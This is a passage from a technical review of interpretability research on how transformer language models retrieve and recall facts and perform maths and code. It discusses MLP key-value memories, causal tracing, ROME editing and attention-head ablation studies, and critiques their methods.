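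The replacements' limited memory could explain part of that pattern, whatever the heads did in the original model. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, studied models built from the start with both attention and state-space layers. When they disabled attention, retrieval fell to 0%. A hybrid has to rely on attention for details that its fixed-size memory cannot hold, so its success is strong evidence that exact retrieval needs attention, but weaker evidence that retrieval was already concentrated in those particular heads in an ordinary transformer, where every head could do it.

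## Recalling facts

Masking Mistral 7B's retrieval heads had little effect on its performance on exam questions that it could answer from facts stored in its weights, since the prompt held nothing to copy. Similarly, a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" has to get "Seattle" from its weights. Researchers commonly say that it comes from the MLP layers. That claim began as an interpretation of the equation for an MLP layer.

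### A lookup inside an MLP layer

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each neuron in an MLP layer works like an entry in a memory. Its weights in the first matrix form a key, kᵢ, and its weights in the second form a value, vᵢ. Without bias terms, the layer computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The dot product measures how well the incoming vector x matches each key, and the activation function f sets negative results to zero. The keys and values here are fixed weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values from each text.

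Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the text so far is "I can only stay for a". The second key matches phrases about a length of time that end in "a". If the dot products are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.7, then f gives 0.2, 1.5 and 0, and the layer adds 0.2 v₁ + 1.5 v₂ to the residual stream. If v₂ points towards "while", this makes "while" more likely. The idealised neuron that adds "in San Francisco" after "Golden Gate Bridge" would store a fact in the same way.

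To see what real keys match, Geva and colleagues took 160 random keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial (one key matched texts ending in "substitutes"), while those in the upper layers were more often topics, such as television shows.

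The researchers then used the unembedding matrix to read the values as words, as the logit lens does. In the upper layers, a value's top word matched the word that followed its key's best-matching text up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the first ten layers, the rate was close to zero.

Most of these patterns concern language and topics rather than facts about the world, and the evidence is largely observational. The neurons also acted in combination. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any of its neurons. Researchers still interpret individual neurons this way. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, starts from the same equation and compares these neurons with the features that autoencoders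 learn.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They tested 1,000 facts that the model knew. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching from a clean run into a corrupted one. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "Space Needle". The noise was three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings, so the model usually stopped giving the right answer. They then restored the clean activation at one layer and one token position at a time.

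The score for a site is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(answer | noise, site restored) − P(answer | noise)

On average, the right answer had a probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy one. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 percentage points, or nearly half of the loss. Sites at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new discovery. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

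These last two figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, which Meng and colleagues took as a sign that the information builds up over several layers. The MLP peak they report at layer 17 is therefore the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the MLP layers help recall facts. The researchers restored the residual stream at the subject's last token as before, but held the MLP layers at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring higher layers still did. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention layers instead. A clean representation of "Space Needle" evidently has little effect on the model's output until the middle MLP layers have processed it.

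The last token of the subject is not always the decisive one. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the effect was concentrated at "Windows".

### From the subject to the answer

Information about the subject still has to reach the end of the prompt, and only attention can carry it there. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this route in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking it at different depths. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they describe three stages:

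- **Enrichment.** Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject at its last token. With the logit lens, the researchers took the 50 top-scoring words there and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark".
- **Passing on the relation.** The last position collects information from the words that specify the question, "is owned by". Blocking this step lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.
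- **Extraction.** In later layers, attention heads at the last position pick out the required attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The first stage retrieves far more than the answer. "Beats Music" comes before "is owned by", and a position can't attend to later words, so the model has to process the name without information about which fact is needed. The measure of enrichment is loose, however, because it counts any uncommon word from the Wikipedia paragraphs as an attribute.

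Some factual knowledge is stored outside the MLP layers, in the attention heads that carry out the third stage. Geva and colleagues observed extraction by attention in about 70% of predictions, and the heads involved often encoded links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Elhelo and Geva later found heads of this kind that map countries to their capitals.

### Editing a fact

Tracing shows where an activation affects the answer, but a claim that a layer stores a fact is about the layer's weights. Meng and colleagues therefore also tried to change a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer as a memory, but it differs from the neuron-level account in using the whole pattern of activity across the layer's neurons as the key. The second matrix, W, maps that pattern to a value (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026, *KnowledgeDebugger*).

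To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key k\* that the layer computes at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts. It then searches for an output v\* that would make the model answer "Paris". Finally, it changes the matrix:

W′ = W + (v\* − W k\*) uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k\* / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

Since uᵀk\* = 1, the new matrix gives W′k\* = v\* exactly. C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and is included to keep the edit from changing the matrix's outputs for other keys.

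After such edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, it did so 40.4% of the time. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where the effects in tracing had also been strongest. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts were stored there.

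An average can hide a mismatch for individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J one by one and then edited each fact at nine different layers. They measured success by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At most layers of GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was close to zero, and at layer 6, the usual choice for editing, it was −0.13. If tracing identified the layers where a fact is stored, editing should work best at those layers. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually change. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained.

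| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the researchers edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explains so much of that variation because edits to the last layer scored lower. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection with other measures of success, other editing methods and other models.

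The researchers also tried making editing more like tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to restore the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing results were then somewhat related to editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

### Why tracing and editing disagree

The simplest reply is that an edit can add a stronger signal somewhere along the route to the answer instead of correcting the original record. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, not that it held the old one.

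In an example from Benz and colleagues, GPT-2 XL reached an edited answer in a noticeably different way from the original one. In the unedited model, signs of the answer to "Elon Musk was born in" first appeared among the logit lens's top ten words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24.

Tracing may also be too unstable to predict anything about a single fact. Benz and colleagues traced recall of the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings of the prompt, and the effect peaked at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave peaks at layers 18 and 14. These few examples are not a systematic test, but if wording alone can move the peak by eight layers, the peak is a poor guide to where the weights hold a fact.

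### Early attention in Qwen models

The work on tracing and editing so far used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model knew. The DeepSeek models were versions of Qwen or Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, so they are not an independent family. Choe's team applied three tests at the subject's last token:

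- **Restoration** is causal tracing, applied separately to attention and MLP layers.
- **Severing** starts from a noisy run with the residual stream restored, then puts back the noisy output of one attention or MLP layer. If the indirect effect falls, the restored signal depended on that layer.
- **Knockout** sets the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero. It measures how many of the model's top 50 words are still close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

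In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoration had its main effect in early MLP layers. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers had the larger effect. Choe and colleagues got a different result when they severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
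|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, attention matters even less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to a difference in how attention and MLP layers are wired. When one attention layer is cut, information can still reach the subject's last token through another. An MLP layer works on only one position, so cutting it leaves no such alternative route. They therefore trust knockout more, because it disables five layers at once. Knocking out early attention in the Qwen models lowered the score substantially, which agrees with the restoration results.

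The results of the two tests could also both be right. Restoration tests whether a layer's clean output is enough to bring the answer back, while severing tests whether the model still depends on that layer once the stream is clean. If early attention in Qwen delivers information about the subject, and MLP layers then use it to recall the fact, restoring attention would help a lot. Once the stream is clean, cutting attention would do little harm and cutting the MLP layers would do a lot, which is the pattern in the table. Qwen could therefore rely on early attention without storing facts there.

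Attention might deliver the earlier parts of a name, as when "Space" and "Needle" are separate tokens. Choe and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference between the model families by repeating restoration with single-token subjects. The difference remained, so early attention in Qwen does more than assemble names, though the experiment doesn't settle whether it stores facts.

Results also varied within families. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and it mattered most in the knockout test of Llama 3.2 3B. Across the Qwen family, restoration implicated both attention and MLP layers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, likewise found strong attention effects in roughly the first five layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and strong MLP effects in its middle layers. Choe and colleagues tested whether MLP width, the number and type of attention heads,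 the tokenizer or vocabulary size explained the differences, but none consistently separated the models.

### Several routes to one fact

Restoring one site at a time can't reveal which layers have to work together. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) therefore looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. They used 2,000 facts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

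Their first operation, *locking*, finds the layer at which the model can stop processing the name. The researchers take the representation of "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy it into every later layer at the same positions, so that no later layer can develop it further. The end point is the earliest layer for which the model still answers "German".

The second operation, *isolating*, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough. It uses a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English":

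1. The first layer in the set receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel".
2. Each later layer in the set receives the output of the previous layer in the set, as if the layers between them did not exist.
3. The skipped layers receive activations from the Bill Gates prompt at the positions of the name.

If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name, because anything they passed on to later words was about Gates.

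Trying every possible set would take too long, so the search is greedy. It starts at the embedding, jumps to the highest layer that preserves the answer, and repeats this from each new layer until it reaches the end point. In the example, the end point was layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 changed the answer to "English", so the search went to layer 4 instead, and from there it could jump to layer 8.

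Hochman and colleagues looked for alternative sets by running the same search without requiring it to finish by the end point. Lengths in the table include the embedding.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main set: average last layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main set: average length | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main sets that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
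| Alternative set: average last layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Alternative set: average length | 9.5 | 10.5 |

A single layer was rarely enough. In the main sets, the gaps were less striking than the paper's title suggests. If layers are numbered from zero, the averages imply that Llama needed 4.9 of its first 5.6 layers and Qwen 7.0 of its first 9.0. Two thirds of Llama's main sets had no gap. The alternative sets skipped many more layers, an average of 6.5 in Llama and 10.4 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the researchers could also join the beginning of the main set to the end of the alternative set and still get the right answer.

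The model also does not always assemble the whole fact at the end point. When the later layers received Merkel's final representation but all earlier layers carried Gates's, Llama failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. In these cases, earlier layers must also send information directly to later words.

Five layers can all be necessary for recalling a fact without each storing a piece of it. Hochman and colleagues point out that a layer may be necessary because it retrieves part of the answer, prepares the name for retrieval, or converts the result into a form that later layers can use. They also treat each layer as a single unit, attention and MLP together, so their results don't show which of the two is necessary.

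Like self-repair, the alternative sets show what a model can do when researchers disrupt it. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these sets in a normal run. The layer where the alternative sets end also depends on the method. Llama's ended at layer 13.9 on average when the skipped layers received activations about Gates, and at 17.7 when they received the latest output from the set. The average length of the main sets hardly changed.

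Hochman and colleagues propose an explanation for the gap between tracing and editing. If a name must pass through several transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any one that the answer depends on, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. They did not test this by editing, and it does not easily account for the late edits in GPT-J, which worked at layer 25 of 28. If GPT-J finishes processing a name as early as Llama and Qwen do, an edit at that layer comes too late to alter a necessary step and more likely overrides a result earlier layers have already produced.

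### How a window can create a peak

Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers together because restoring a single layer had so little effect. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) show in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* how restoring a group of layers together can mislead. They studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text and can attend to words on both sides. To corrupt a prompt, they hid the subject instead of adding noise. They scored each restoration from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full recovery of the answer).

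Restoring the subject's tokens across a ten-layer window produced two peaks, one at layers 0–8 and another at layers 18–25. MLP layers dominated both, which suggested that the model looks up or decodes facts in two places. When Guo and colleagues tested the layers in these peaks one at a time, the second peak disappeared.

| Restored at the subject's tokens | Effect |
|---|---|
| Any single MLP layer in either peak | About 0.03 or less |
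| Attention in layer 0 | 0.24 |
| MLP layers 1–8 | 0.78 |
| Attention in layer 0 and MLP layers 1–8 | 0.94 |

Guo and colleagues call the late peak an artefact of adding up many small, redundant contributions. But testing single layers doesn't distinguish the two peaks, because each early MLP layer also had almost no effect alone. The early layers stand out only when tested as a group. In a separate comparison, restoring all the MLP outputs in the early peak gave an effect of 0.92, compared with 0.21 for the late peak.

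To find out how the peaks were related, the researchers restored one while keeping the other corrupted. Restoring the complete early layers normally gave an effect of 0.95, but this fell to 0.02 when they kept the late layers corrupted. Restoring the late layers gave full recovery whether or not they kept the early layers corrupted. The late layers therefore carry a result that the early layers have already produced, and restoring their saved activations restores that result.

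In GPT-2 XL also, a strong effect for a window of ten layers could come from one important layer, from several that only work together, or from many small contributions. Meng and colleagues' check on single layers makes the first explanation unlikely but does not rule out the other two.

The first attention layer has a special role in LLaDA because the subject's tokens can attend to the words after them. When Guo and colleagues let those tokens attend only to the words that express the relation, the layer kept 84% of its effect. The early MLP layers thus receive the name combined with the question, whereas in GPT-2 XL a name at the start of a prompt has to serve as the key by itself. A second diffusion model, Dream-7B, showed a similar pattern.

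### What "facts are stored in MLP layers" can still mean

In some small transformers, MLP layers literally store facts. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, built MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts and inserted them into transformers trained on a synthetic recall task. Replacing the MLP layer replaced the facts, with almost no errors on the facts that were meant to stay the same. Existing editing methods scored as low as about 30% when they had to change a tenth of the facts.

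In these layers, a fact has no neuron of its own. Every fact contributes to the same weights, so a lookup returns the right value plus interference from all the others. This is an efficient arrangement, because the number of facts F that W parameters can hold grows about as fast as information theory allows:

F ∝ W / log W

Garcia and colleagues argue that storing facts in individual neurons would scale worse than this, and worse than language models do in practice. If they are right, searching for the neuron that holds a fact will usually fail, even when the layer stores the fact.

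Their experiments also show that a model can store a fact without being able to use it reliably. An MLP layer could return the right value for every exact key and still give wrong answers inside a transformer, because attention supplied slightly inaccurate keys. Recall became reliable only when the right value scored clearly higher than any other value. Damage to attention can therefore make a model fail on a fact that its MLP layers still store.

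For full language models, the evidence supports a claim about MLP layers as a group: in GPT-2 XL and LLaDA, the answer depends heavily on what a run of these layers adds at the subject's tokens. The evidence does not show which layer stores a particular fact, and it does not rule out that attention heads store some facts too, especially in Qwen. Tracing is unlikely to settle either point, because it copies activations rather than weights. Copying weights between two models, as Sun and colleagues did for instructions, would test storage more directly, provided that only one of the models can recall the fact.

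## Mathematics, code and reasoning skills

A school maths problem might say that Laurie collected 36 shells, Ben collected a third as many, and Alan collected four times as many as Ben. To work out that Alan has 48, a model must find the numbers in the text, choose the right operations and do two calculations. A benchmark of such problems therefore measures several capacities at once.

Two groups of researchers have searched all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B for the ones that matter most for mathematics. One group traced most of the effect to two heads, and the other listed 59.

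### Removing heads in random groups

The simplest search is to ablate one head at a time and run the benchmark for each, which takes 1,024 runs. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) needed only 100 in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They ablated about 20 heads in each run and afterwards worked out which heads had caused the drops in accuracy.

Suppose a model scores 80% when intact, 50% without heads A and B, 80% without B and C, and 50% without A and C. The simplest explanation is that removing A lowers the score by 30 points and removing B or C has no effect. With 1,024 heads and only 100 runs, many sets of effects would fit the results equally well, so the researchers have to assume that only a few heads matter. Compressed sensing, a method from signal processing, relies on this assumption. If k out of N possible causes matter and their effects add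 up, the number of measurements it needs grows roughly with k log(N/k) instead of N.

For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, the search had four steps:

1. Draw 100 random sets of heads, balanced so that each head is in about two of them.
2. For each set, replace the heads' outputs with zeros and measure the model's accuracy on 100 problems.
3. Estimate the effects of all the heads together by fitting the equation below.
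4. Select the five heads with the most negative effects.

yᵢ ≈ b + Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here yᵢ is the accuracy in run i, b is the accuracy of the intact model, and xⱼ is the effect of ablating head j. Φᵢⱼ is 1 if run i ablated head j and 0 if it did not. Bair and colleagues fitted the equation with Lasso regression, which chooses the values of b and x that minimise

(1 / 2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|

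where M is the number of runs. The first part penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises every effect that differs from zero, so a head gets a non-zero estimate only if it improves the predictions enough. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

The equation has no term for heads that can replace one another, as in self-repair. If removing two such heads together does extra damage, the regression treats it as noise. Two ablations per head is also very few. In three repetitions of 100 runs each, the five selected heads included, on average, only a third of the five heads that did the most damage when ablated individually. With 300 runs, the share rose to 53%.

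### Two heads account for most of the loss

The intact model scored 78.5% on GSM8K and 85.3% on Arithmetic, a set of plain sums. The table shows the change in percentage points after removing five heads. The last column averages four tests: HellaSwag (everyday situations), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

| Heads removed | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
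|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected on GSM8K, output set to zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five selected on GSM8K, output set to its average | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
| Five random heads, output set to zero | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Ablating the selected heads reduces mathematics performance far more than ablating random heads, but reduces performance on the general benchmarks no more. The choice of replacement value makes little difference, and heads selected on one maths dataset also matter for the other. Performance fell most on Arithmetic, which Bair and colleagues scored as a multiple-choice test, like the general benchmarks. This suggests that the heads do more than help the model write long answers, such as the written solutions GSM8K requires.

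Two of the five heads, L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16, counting from zero) and L15H13, account for most of this effect. Removing only these two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues made seven lists of maths heads for this model, using several search methods and both datasets, and only these two heads appear on all seven. The other three heads on each list varied between searches. The researchers fixed the number of heads per list at five in advance, deliberately setting it high to allow for search errors.

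The selected heads are not sufficient. In preliminary tests, Bair and colleagues kept only these heads and ablated most of the others, and the model performed poorly.

### Smaller models, code and question formats

Bair and colleagues ran the same search on six models. They found that removing five heads usually lowered larger models' scores by more points, and concluded that larger models concentrate capacities in fewer heads.

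| Model | GSM8K, intact | GSM8K, five heads removed | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% | 10.1% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% | 24.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% | 37.8% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.5% | 31.9% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% | 22.1% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 45.8% | 22.5% | 51% |

A model that scores 33% has fewer points to lose than one that scores 79%. As a share of the original score, the loss shrinks with size in the Llama models and follows no clear trend in the Qwen models. But five heads are 1% of the heads in the smallest Llama model and 0.3% of those in the largest Qwen model, so the conclusion depends on whether one counts the number of heads or their share of the total.

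The smallest model's GSM8K heads also seem to matter less for arithmetic than those of the larger Llamas. Removing them lowered the model's Arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%, and a separate search on Arithmetic selected five different heads. The GSM8K heads in this model therefore probably do not perform calculation.

For code, the researchers used MBPP, a set of short programming tasks in Python. Removing five heads lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's score from 36% to zero, while its general score fell by 2.2 points. Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.7 of its 58.4 points, and no single head accounted for most of the loss. In one run, removing the top-ranked code head lowered the score by 1.4 points, and removing all five lowered it by 16. Four search methods agreed on only one code head, L24H31. Removing the heads selected on MBPP also lowered the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, by about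 16 points.

Results on a fourth benchmark, WMDP, show how easily a researcher could mislabel a head. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing head L0H14 lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below chance for questions with four options. The head does not appear specific to hazardous knowledge, because removing it had a similar effect on MMLU, which covers ordinary school and university subjects. Removing it did not lower the score on ARC Challenge. Bair and colleagues therefore think the head helps the model handle the format of multiple-choice knowledge questions. But ARC Challenge also uses that format, so the head may respond to something narrower, such as the way a test presents its options.

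### Heads that many tasks depend on

The searches also found a few heads whose removal damaged several capacities at once. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. Llama 3.1 8B has three, all in its first two layers. The table shows the change in percentage points after removing each one.

| Tests | Without L0H31 | Without L1H29 | Without L1H31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −5.8 | −81.3 | −81.2 |
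| Code | −47.0 | −63.4 | −40.9 |
| Swearing and rhyming | −6.7 | +0.3 | −8.0 |
| General benchmarks | −13.2 | −37.9 | −25.8 |

Removing L1H29 alone lowered the GSM8K score about twice as much as removing all five maths heads. The researchers left the universal heads out of their lists, so "maths heads" means the heads that are needed for mathematics but largely not for other tasks, rather than the heads that mathematics depends on most.

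Without L1H29, the model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K, and it answered every MBPP task with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. The name "universal" slightly overstates the head's role, since the model could still produce swear words and rhymes without it.

L0H31 puts nearly all its attention on the first token, and Bair and colleagues suggest that it may help later heads form attention sinks. They do not explain the other two heads. Some of the damage may also come from replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, since an unfamiliar value in layer 1 could disturb every layer after it. The researchers compared zero ablation with mean ablation only for the maths heads.

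### Eight functions and a probe

*Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of functions from cognitive science rather than with a benchmark score. Its dataset, CogQA, contains 570 questions from five existing benchmarks, including GSM8K. OpenAI's GPT-4o split the questions into 3,402 subquestions, and human annotators checked the results. Each subquestion has one of eight labels: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference or decision-making.

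One question is what an $80 newspaper subscription costs after a 45% discount. Finding the normal price and the percentage in the text counts as retrieval, while working out the $36 discount and the $44 final price counts as mathematical calculation.

To find heads for each function, Ma and colleagues trained a probe on the outputs of all the heads together:

1. Have the model answer each subquestion, with the earlier subquestions and their answers in the prompt.
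2. Record every head's output at up to five key tokens of the answer and average it over those tokens.
3. Train a small neural network to predict from these outputs which of the eight functions the subquestion called for.
4. Score each head by how much it contributes to the network's prediction.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the network chose the right function 83.7% of the time on held-out data. The score of head h for function c is

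I(h, c) = average of (∂s_c / ∂x_h) · x_h

where x_h is the head's recorded output and s_c is the network's score for that function. The derivative measures how sensitive s_c is to small changes in the head's output. Multiplying it by the output gives a rough estimate of how much s_c would fall if the head contributed nothing.

Finally, the researchers ranked the heads by score and kept those before the "elbow", the point where the curve of scores stops falling steeply. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left 59 heads for calculation, 105 for recall, 118 for retrieval and 139 for inference. Ma and colleagues describe the heads for each function as sparse. But the eight lists have 828 entries in total and the model has 1,024 heads, so either many heads are on several lists or most heads are on at least one.

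### Why one search finds two heads and the other 59

This score takes the derivative through the probe, not through the rest of Llama, so a head ranks highly if its output helps this classifier recognise a calculation step, whether or not Llama uses that output to calculate. In the subscription example, the only token recorded for the discount is "36". A head that detects that the answer is a number would help the probe without helping to calculate it.

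Bair and colleagues measured damage to the model's accuracy. Their method gives a head a low score if the model can make up for its loss, and they removed the universal heads from the results. A redundant head could therefore be on Ma and colleagues' list but not on theirs. Both cut-offs are also conventions, since one group fixed the number at five and the other chose it based on the shape of a curve.

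Both groups tested their heads on GSM8K and found similar effects. Ma and colleagues suppressed their 59 maths heads by multiplying the outputs by a number close to zero, and Llama's score on 100 problems fell from 82 to 38. Bair and colleagues reduced the score from 78.5% to 37.8% with five heads. The samples differ, but suppressing dozens more heads seems to have had little additional effect. If the 59 include L16H21 and L15H13, those two could account for most of the drop.

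Ma and colleagues also tried to improve performance by shifting the heads' outputs towards their average on correctly answered questions and away from their average on the others. Shifting the maths heads raised the score from 82 to 84 out of 100 problems, but shifting the heads for semantic understanding also raised it to 84, so the gain was not specific to the maths heads.

### Retrieval heads, recall heads and double dissociation

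CogQA distinguishes finding information in the text from recalling it from memory, so it can directly test for double dissociation. Ma and colleagues removed the heads listed for one function and measured performance on the other. They identified the retrieval heads with the probe, not by looking for copied tokens as in needle tests. The table shows the share of outputs unaffected by the removal.

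| Heads removed | Llama 3.1 8B: retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B: recall | Qwen3 8B: retrieval | Qwen3 8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7% | 83.8% | 75.3% | 53.5% |
| Retrieval heads | 8.2% | 33.3% | 38.2% | 57.6% |
| Recall heads | 75.3% | 38.4% | 71.2% | 30.3% |

In Qwen3 8B, retrieval and recall can be impaired separately. Removing the retrieval heads harmed retrieval much more than removing random heads did, but harmed recall slightly less. Removing the recall heads harmed recall but affected retrieval about as much as removing random heads did. These results therefore can't be explained by one function simply being more fragile than the other.

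Only half of the pattern appears in Llama. The recall heads are fairly specific to recall, but the retrieval heads are not specific to retrieval, since removing them harmed recall at least as much as removing the recall heads did. The percentages imply a test set of 99 recall questions, so the difference between 33% and 38% is five answers and could be chance. The fall from 84% to 33% is far too large to be chance.

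A model has to read the question to recall the fact it asks for, so heads that carry information forward from the prompt could be necessary for both functions, even if the fact itself comes from elsewhere. If so, "retrieval" is too narrow a name for what these heads do in Llama.

The result also depends on the scoring measure. Ma and colleagues used a second one, COMET, which developers of translation systems use to rate how closely one text matches another. Llama's COMET score for recall was 72.1 with the retrieval heads removed and 56.9 with the recall heads removed, compared with 87.9 with randomly chosen heads removed. On this measure, removing each set of heads harmed its own function more than removing the other set did, as in Qwen.

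Another experiment separated the functions less clearly. Ma and colleagues removed Llama's retrieval heads throughout a chain of subquestions and looked at the later steps that the intact model had answered correctly. Without the heads, the model got all of those that involved calculation, inference, logic or decisions wrong. The researchers interpreted this as a hierarchy in which higher functions depend on retrieval. However, the heads were also missing during the later steps, so those steps may have failed because they received wrong information from earlier ones or because they needed the same heads directly.

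### Outputs that change and outputs that are wrong

Ma and colleagues computed what they call accuracy in that table by comparing each output with the intact model's output, and counted it as unaffected if the two were similar enough in wording or meaning. They did not check the outputs against the right answers, so a wrong answer that stays wrong counts as a success, and one that becomes right may count as damage. The measure can also miss errors in calculation, because sentences such as "The discount is $46" and "The discount is $36" share most of their words.

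This may be one reason the results for mathematics are weak. The table shows the share of calculation outputs left unaffected in five of the six models.

| Model | Random heads removed | Maths heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2% | 53.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 36.3% | 16.9% |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 43.8% | 43.8% |

In Llama 3.2 3B, removing random heads changed more outputs than removing the maths heads, and in Yi 1.5 6B both changed equally many. Removing random heads also had a slightly larger effect on logical reasoning in Qwen3 8B (20.3% of outputs were unaffected, against 21.9% for the selected heads) and on recall in Yi 1.5 6B (38.4% against 41.4%). In most other comparisons, removing the selected heads had the larger effect, often by a wide margin. Some of the most striking figures come from small samples. The percentages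 for decision-making, which reach zero in one model, are consistent with a test set of only 22 questions.

The Llama 3.2 3B result also casts doubt on the GSM8K test. Removing the model's maths heads lowered its GSM8K score from 64 to 34, but Ma and colleagues report no random control for that benchmark. If removing random heads harms the model's CogQA calculations as much as removing its maths heads does, it might also lower the GSM8K score as much.

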